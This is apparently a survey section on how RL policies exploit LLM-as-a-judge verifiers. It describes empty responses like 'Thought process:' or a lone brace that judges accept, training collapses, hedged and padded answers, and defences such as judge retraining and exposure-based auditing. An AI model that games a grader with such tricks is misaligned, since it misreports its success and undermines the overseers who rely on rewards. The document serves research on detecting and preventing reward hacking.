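The answers in these tests were all attempts to solve the problem. A policy in training can also produce responses that are not, and it learns to produce more of them if they are rewarded. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered an extreme case when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that normally open a solution, such as "Thought process:", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked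 these as correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were "Thought process:" by the end.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such responses as answers to questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases in four languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The next table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and dataset.

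| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and the judge from Su and colleagues are models trained for grading, and the rest are general-purpose models. The trained judges do better on average, but they can have very specific weaknesses. On problems from the AIME maths competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and the word "Solution" 0.1% of the time. A developer who tried only a few strings could easily conclude that this judge was safe. General-Verifier also made the policy worse when Aggarwal and colleagues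 trained on mathematical objects, and responses without an answer are one possible cause.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal these weaknesses. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B (Cohen's kappa of 0.88) agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did (0.90). Llama-3-70B scored 92.5% on VerifyBench, yet it accepted four in five of the empty responses.

A larger judge is not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on real answers hardly agreed with human ones (kappa 0.10). Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers therefore recommend medium-sized judges, although the pattern comes from a single model family. Llama-3-8B did nearly as badly as Llama-3-70B.

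Removing the question from the judge's prompt had a much larger effect. The table shows the average acceptance rates for two of the judges.

| Dataset | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions, many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
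| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Both this result and the rise at the largest sizes may occur because a large judge solves the question itself, finds that its answer matches the reference, and replies "yes" without weighing the response. Without the question, it has to compare the response with the reference. This does not explain why the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions whose reference answers are often long.

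Removing the question can make the judge misgrade answers, because the correct grade often depends on the question, as with "26 torr". Zhao and colleagues recommend removing it only for maths. Their comparison covers empty responses, so it does not measure how many near matches or correct answers the judge would misgrade without the question.

Having the judge reason before giving its verdict was not a reliable defence either. When Zhao and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

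Some newer judges resist these responses almost completely, but others do not. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of empty or deceptive response on 471 maths problems. The deceptive ones include bare claims to be correct and text that imitates a system message. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted an opening phrase on 1.5% of the problems, the single word "True" on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems and each of the other 13 responses on at most 3.2%.

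Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for both of these models, so omitting it does not always prevent the problem. With the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. When Zhao and colleagues prompted that model for an immediate verdict, without reasoning, it accepted each of their ten responses on at most a third of the questions in every dataset, with or without the question in the prompt. The acceptance rate therefore depends on both the model and the exact prompt, so a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to measure it again.

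### A more accurate judge that failed in training

A judge can reward a wrong answer in training only if the policy produces it, so high acceptance rates in a test do not show what happens in training. Huang and colleagues followed several judges through training and compared the reward with a gold check, in which GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

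The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the reward came from a hybrid of a rule checker and a model judge. Such a hybrid does not protect against empty responses, because they fail the rule check and always reach the model judge.

One of the judges was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in grading. Another was the same model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to grade. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

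The fine-tuned judge did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades did not, and those grades fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to output either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from before the collapse averaged only 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with rules alone and 57.3% for one trained with the untrained judge. On another maths dataset, using the fine-tuned judge lowered the score from 58.7% to 55.5%.

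Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the gold check here, also accepts some empty responses. Such errors would have hidden part of the decline, which makes the divergence more convincing.

The rewards from the untrained judge and from xVerify-3B, one of the classifiers trained to return only a label, stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout. With xVerify-3B, the gap between the reward and the gold check stayed below 0.004, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 was still rising at the end of the run.

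Huang and colleagues also tested the judges directly with 13 kinds of deceptive or empty response. For six representative kinds, the fine-tuned judge's acceptance rates ranged from 10.6% to 35.0% and the untrained judge's from 5.3% to 25.5%, while xVerify-3B's never exceeded 1.1%. They suggest that the policy was not strong enough to discover the untrained judge's weaknesses.

Lyu and colleagues later provided some evidence for this. They fine-tuned a policy to produce such responses occasionally, then trained it on hard questions against each of the two judges. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three. When they tested the judges separately, the fine-tuned one accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. Which responses training finds depends on their exposure, which is this acceptance rate multiplied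 by how often the policy produces the response.

Besides fine-tuning, the prompts may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues included the question in the trained judges' prompts but not in the untrained model's, and Lyu and colleagues kept those prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that seeing the question can make a judge accept more empty responses, so it may have contributed to the fine-tuned judge's failure. Seeing the question cannot be enough to cause the failure on its own, because xVerify also received the question and was not exploited.

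Huang and colleagues think that xVerify is safer because it writes no reasoning, which a deceptive response can steer, for instance by opening with a confident claim to be correct. They also suggest that training a model to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore surface features. Zhao and colleagues' results imply that leaving out the reasoning is not enough, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of empty responses when it replied with only "yes" or "no". The judges that have been hardest to fool, xVerify and the one from Su and colleagues, were both trained to grade and return only a label. General-Verifier and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge were also trained to grade, but they write out their reasoning, and both were easy to fool. This comparison covers only four judges, which also differ in other ways, including their training data.

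All of these judges saw a reference answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies against judges that saw no reference, and the exploits were fluent, ordinary-looking wrong solutions.

### Making judges harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding examples of empty responses to its training data. They started from the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train a 7B judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. That sentence usually announces what the solution will do, such as finding the median of the donations, without doing it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data.

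The resulting judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten appeared in its training data. It did not become noticeably too strict, since its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge from Su and colleagues.

Most of the improvement over an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, however, came from training on the original 160,000 answers, which cut the share of empty responses accepted from 12.6% to 1.1%. This already made the judge far more resistant than its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. The added examples helped most in the worst cases. On NaturalReasoning, the judge from Su and colleagues accepted several of the empty responses about 11% of the time, while the repaired judge accepted each at most 2.9% of the time.

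The repair also does little to help the judge reject near matches, because a truncated solution contains no answer to compare with the reference. The repaired judge scored 94.5% on VerifyBench and 84.4% on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for the judge from Su and colleagues. To learn to reject near matches, a judge needs to train on wrong answers that look right, such as the examples of typical errors in CompassVerifier's training data.

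Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that tested a similar repair during training. With the original judge, five of ten runs on a maths dataset collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that the judge would accept, then fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. When they repeated the search on the repaired judges, they still found strings that the judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policy in these runs did not find them, but a stronger policy or a longer run might.

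Another defence is to leave less to the model judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as sending messages and changing calendar entries. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions. Code checks the names of the tools, the order and timing of the actions, and fields with exact values. A model judge grades only free text, such as the wording of a message.

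On 450 human-labelled runs, this combined verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A model judge alone had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. The combined verifier still uses a model judge for a small part of its grading, and one agent learned during training to get false acceptances by overwhelming that judge. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's text.

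## Which judging errors training finds

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited the more accurate of two judges. A judge's error rate is measured on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy changes its answers in response to the grades. How much an error harms training depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else about the answer. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average rewards for wrong and correct answers, ρ⁺ and 1 − ρ⁻, then fit into one expression:

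expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × c = ρ⁺ + J × c

In a group where a share s of the answers is correct, the mean reward is about ρ⁺ + J × s. GRPO subtracts this mean, which cancels ρ⁺ and leaves J × (c − s). Random errors therefore shrink the difference between correct and wrong answers to J times its original size, and reverse it only if J is negative. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ.

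For example, the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones has a J of 0.50. If a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, this judge accepts 46% of all answers, σ is about 0.50, and the gap is about 1.0. With a perfect checker, the gap would be 1/0.433, or 2.3.

The sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above zero, correct answers earn more on average, and the policy improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker.
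- If J is zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the policy drifts.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards at chosen rates while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J, but real runs have a fixed length and may end before reaching it. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

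Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, and it reached 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

### Errors the policy can trigger

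The derivation treats ρ⁺ as a constant, but a judge's mistakes usually depend on features of the answer, such as an opening phrase or a rounded number. If the policy learns to include such a feature, more of its wrong answers earn the reward and ρ⁺ rises. J can fall from near 1 to 0 during the run.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created errors of this kind on purpose. The task was to add and subtract decimals, so an exact checker could serve as the gold check. They added one fault at a time to the checker that supplied the reward and trained two policies for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct after training.

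| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
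| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. The "python" fault initially let through far fewer wrong answers, but it destroyed both policies.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different behaviours along with them. The policy that learned "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answers and then mostly solved the problem as usual. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, the advantages fell to zero, and learning stopped at 64.3%. The policy that learned "python" wrote code and then made up the code's output, and training reinforced this even though it produced wrong answers.

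Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would get under the gold check. They trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for instance, the policy ended up repeating the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, at 68% accuracy for "to the result". Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because the policy stopped using them before they spread.

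Of these faults, the 10% tolerance most resembles accepting near matches. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all of the policy's approximate answers, so training stalled. A follow-up experiment halved the tolerated range by accepting errors on only one side of the right number. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

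A less reliable trigger harmed training less. When "python" worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. This is probably because such a trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, and honest attempts earn more once the policy solves over half of the questions.

Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This only works if the checker accepts some correct answers. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the policy gets no signal there.

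Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some training steps. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough for runs that had plateaued to improve, though with a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required it on half the steps. In most cases, the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so the policies learned only from the steps with the exact checker.

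### Exposure

A trigger also has to occur before training can reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it never wrote "python", and the fault had no effect. Lyu and colleagues turn this idea into a prediction. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it can expect to earn in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

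The runs used 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.003 × 0.90 ≈ 0.7 times. Exposure therefore predicts that training will find the first pattern sooner, even though a test of the judge alone would rank the second as the greater danger.

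Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and the 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer described earlier as the patterns. The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which puts their exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the proportions across patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's acceptance rate for it.

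There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and either hard or easy questions.
- 9 runs used three further judges on hard questions.
- 3 control runs used a policy with no added patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and in 5 it was neither the most accepted nor the most frequent.

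Acceptance rates still help identify patterns at risk of exploitation. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7%. Predicting that judges less accurate on ordinary answers would be more exploitable did worse than chance, at 37.9%.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. On average, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, so exploitation of the pattern with an exposure of 6.1 rewards per step should begin around step 43. The pattern with an exposure of 0.7 would need about 400 steps, longer than the run. In the main runs, exploitation never began for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues used the same threshold to predict whether exploitation would occur in each of the nine runs with the additional judges, and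 they were right about eight.

In each of six additional runs, the researchers added only two patterns, which together made up a more realistic 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher acceptance rate or the higher frequency. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard questions

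Questions counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard questions with added patterns, but in none of the 12 on easy questions. Even a pattern with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread on easy questions.

The difference arises because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. On a hard question, an accepted empty answer may be the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. On an easy question, it may be one of seven rewarded answers, which gives it only +0.38. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit in their runs received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard questions as on easy ones.

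Difficulty can even change the direction of learning. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability a and an average answer with probability q, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers on hard questions and 64% on easy ones. An answer pattern that they accept 60% of the time therefore has an expected advantage of +0.96 on hard questions and −0.08 on easy ones, where an honest attempt has a higher expected reward.

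The researchers then multiplied this expected advantage by the pattern's frequency. The product separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of comparisons, slightly better than the 97.4% for exposure. The hard and easy questions also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

### What happens after a patch

To simulate repairing a judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. They recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate predicted it in none.

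In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, it blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy found another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. The one wrong prediction was for a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all answers. That pattern had almost no advantage over an average answer, so it did not spread.

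Exposure predicts only which exploit takes over first. In two of the additional runs, this was a lone opening brace, which the policy produced about four times as often as "Thought process:". But the judge accepted the brace 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86%. Once most responses in a group were braces, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could beat the group's average reward, and "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by the end of both runs.

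All this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with integer answers. The policy produced the patterns because the researchers had taught it to, and in the main runs about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained them. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. The control runs showed no exploitation, though a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might find patterns without being taught them.

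### Errors that many questions share

Unlike these patterns, near matches usually depend on the question. An answer of "4.9 kJ" can earn a reward only where the reference is "4.9 J", while an opening brace can earn one on any question.

Code tests offer a natural example of errors tied to single questions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 stricter tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 steps, the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of rewarded answers that failed the stricter tests did not grow.

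Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to predict which tasks would reward such answers, and the predictions correlated closely with what happened (0.80). So an audit found the errors, but they caused little measurable harm. One reason may be that only about half of the programs that failed the stricter tests were actually wrong.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer another possible reason. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication questions, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the false-positive rate.

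With GRPO, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points when the same wrong answer was rewarded on every question, but fell by 10 points when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one. The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the policy more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it on one makes the policy less likely to. When each question had its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the questions shared a wrong answer.

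In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer spreads if the share of questions on which the judge accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. As in the condition on hard and easy questions, the wrong answer has to do better than an average answer.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The policy's accuracy was 98.7% after removing the wrong answer that all questions shared, and 90.9% after removing scattered errors instead. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The learning rate affected the size of these effects and sometimes their direction.

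It is unclear how this applies to near matches. Each is a different string, but a habit such as leaving out conditions could get wrong answers accepted on many questions. Shared errors in the toy model were always identical strings, so the experiment did not test such habits.

### Errors in ranking

When rewards can fall between 0 and 1, a judge can give the wrong scores and still rank answers correctly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examined this using rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. The policy had to explain which features of a request led to the decision. A program could work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers had the correct score for every explanation.

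They compared this exact checker with seven kinds of faulty checker. Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The next table shows the exact checker and five of the faulty ones. The policy's true score before training was 0.731.

| What the checker rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
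| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact score, but similar features count as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Naming the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Naming enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Exact score, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

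The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two checkers that did not penalise extra features. In one run it went from naming about 5 features to nearly 9. The checker that looked only at the decision had the highest selection error, but it did less damage because almost every answer earned full marks, which left 137 of its 150 training steps with no learning signal.

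The random errors did harm here. Although each feature had only a 15% chance of an error, about 80% of the explanations contained at least one.

One of the seven faulty checkers used a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify the features that an explanation named. This checker had a selection error of 0.090 and tended to score explanations slightly too low. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact checker. In the original setup, for the same amount of misranking that reached the policy, checkers that scored explanations too high did more than twice as much damage as those that scored them too low.

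In ten further runs with different models and software, training with the checker that rewarded naming enough features always produced a lower true score than exact training. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, so the audit can detect a problem but cannot predict its size.

### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the rewards and answers from training are not enough on their own to guarantee that a developer will notice exploitation.

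Two tasks can have the same questions and the same judge, even though every answer the judge accepts is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The judge gives the same rewards in both, so the policy trains identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based only on that record must therefore go off in both cases or in neither. The same argument shows that no method using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

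The proof assumes that nobody uses other knowledge about the task. A person who reads an answer that is just a brace knows that it doesn't answer a maths question. Empty answers like this are therefore easy to catch, but fluent answers that nearly match the reference are harder to spot.

Moya and colleagues also show in a simulation that accuracy can rise before it falls. This happened when 30% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start of training. When the initial share was 10%, accuracy kept improving, and when it was 50%, accuracy declined throughout.

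They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

To prevent this, the researchers audited some accepted answers during training, which revealed their true grades. They used these grades to make wrong accepted answers less likely, and adjusted each update so that it did not slow the growth in overall acceptance, so probability moved from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits were always right, which is hard to achieve for free text.

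### What to measure before and during a run

Before training, a developer can sample answers from the starting policy, grade them with the judge, and have people or a stronger grader check a random selection of accepted and rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, since a benchmark contains other models' answers. Hard questions need their own sample because exploits receive the largest advantages there.

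The next step is to look for features that the wrongly accepted answers share, then test how often the judge accepts wrong answers with each feature across several hundred questions. Multiplying this rate by the feature's frequency and the number of answers per step gives the feature's exposure. Known exploits that do not appear in the sample are also worth testing.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each version of the policy and each set of questions, about 5% of the answers in one run. If a pattern appears in none of them, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, so it would be rewarded at most 0.19 times per step. This limit holds only for the starting policy.

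During training, the most important measurement is a gold check on a fresh sample of answers, plotted next to the reward, and it has to be frequent. In Lyu and colleagues' runs with two added patterns, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late. They evaluated 200 answers every 10 steps. A sample of that size has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline of a point or two.

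The developer can also track how often the judge accepts each common pattern, how long the answers are, and how many groups receive identical rewards. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read the answers. If the gold check score falls while the reward rises, the developer should stop the run, repair the judge, and measure exposure again before restarting, because another pattern may have the highest exposure after the repair.

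## Answers that cover several candidates

A policy that is uncertain of an answer can hedge by listing several candidates, or by giving an answer vague enough to cover several, and leave the judge to pick out the right one. Unlike a lone brace or "Thought process:", a hedged answer often contains the reference answer, so a judge that looks for the reference in the response will find it.

### What counts as hedging

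Suppose a question describes a patient's symptoms and asks for the diagnosis, and the reference answer is "tuberculosis". The table shows five ways to hedge. Giving a range only works for numerical answers, so that example uses a different question, whose reference answer is 7.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| List | Pneumonia, tuberculosis or bronchitis |
| Answer with a fallback | Pneumonia, or possibly tuberculosis |
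| Broad term | A lung infection |
| Range | Between 0 and 10 |
| Change of answer | The working concludes tuberculosis, but the last line says pneumonia |

A change of answer can only mislead a judge that reads the whole response, not just the last line.

An answer can express doubt without hedging between candidates. "Probably tuberculosis, but I'm not certain" commits to one diagnosis, so a judge can mark it right or wrong. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions, counts a response with the right names as correct even if it adds that it would need to double-check them.

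Expressions of doubt are worth keeping because they give some information about whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of the answers that expressed doubt were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. Doubt is a weak signal, since 75.3% of the wrong answers expressed none, but a reward that penalised every "probably" would teach the policy to stop expressing it.

Some questions have several correct answers, so a list may be the best response. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative answers to 49,938 questions from three question-answering datasets and found well-supported ones for 19.0%. If a doctor asks which diseases could explain the symptoms, "pneumonia, tuberculosis or bronchitis" is a proper reply, but it is a hedge if the question asks which disease the patient has.

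### When hedging pays

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and the policy's candidates are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, from most to least likely. Let a_k be the probability that the judge accepts a list of k candidates that contains the reference, so a₁ is the probability that it accepts the correct answer on its own. If the judge rejects every list without the reference, listing k candidates earns more than committing to the best one when

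a_k × (p₁ + … + p_k) > a₁ × p₁

The next table works this out for three candidates with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The numbers are invented to illustrate the condition.

| Candidates listed | Chance that one is right | Lenient judge accepts | Expected reward | Strict judge accepts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
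| 3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the lenient judge, the policy does best by listing all three candidates, even though the judge rejects half of the lists that contain the reference answer. With the strict judge, it does best by giving a single answer. The difference between the two judges is not large. Listing two candidates gets a higher expected reward than giving one once the judge accepts more than 54% of the lists that contain the reference answer.

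Hedging raises the expected reward most easily when p₁ is low. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a list can raise it only if a_k is greater than a₁ × p₁. If the policy's best candidate is right 90% of the time, the judge has to accept lists more than 90% as often as single answers. If the policy has five equally likely candidates, listing all five raises the expected reward even when the judge accepts such lists only a little over a fifth as often as single answers. The incentive to hedge is therefore strongest on hard questions, where an accepted answer also gets the largest advantage.

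A vague answer can cover every candidate. If the answer to a counting question is certainly between 0 and 10, the response "between 0 and 10" is never wrong. With p₁ = 0.4 and a₁ = 0.95, this response earns a higher expected reward than the most likely single answer if the judge accepts it more than 38% of the time.

Like other exploits, hedging can spread without the policy reasoning about it. The policy only has to hedge sometimes and receive more reward for its hedged answers than the group's average. How soon hedging spreads should depend on exposure, but Lyu and colleagues measured exposure only for empty and deceptive responses.

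### Hedging in training

If a reward only checks whether the response contains the reference, a_k equals a₁ for a list of any length, and each extra candidate raises the expected reward. Several groups have seen policies exploit this. *R1-Searcher* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, tried such a reward and got long responses that contained the right answer among irrelevant material. In early experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), another search-training method, the policy wrote overlong answers to improve its chances of including the right one. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a recording. The model listed many emotion words because each one might match the reference, so the developers added length penalties.

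A length penalty does not always stop hedging. *MaskSearch* (2025) compared three rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy. When the reward was the share of the reference's words that appeared in the answer, the policy padded its answers with irrelevant information. Adding a length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the policy then listed several candidates within the limit. This is partly because the penalty starts only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, so the policy can give eight one-word candidates for a one-word reference without penalty.

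The third reward was a verdict from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The policy trained with it scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on word matches alone and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. However, a Qwen 72B model also graded this comparison, so any hedged answers that such a judge accepts would have counted as correct.

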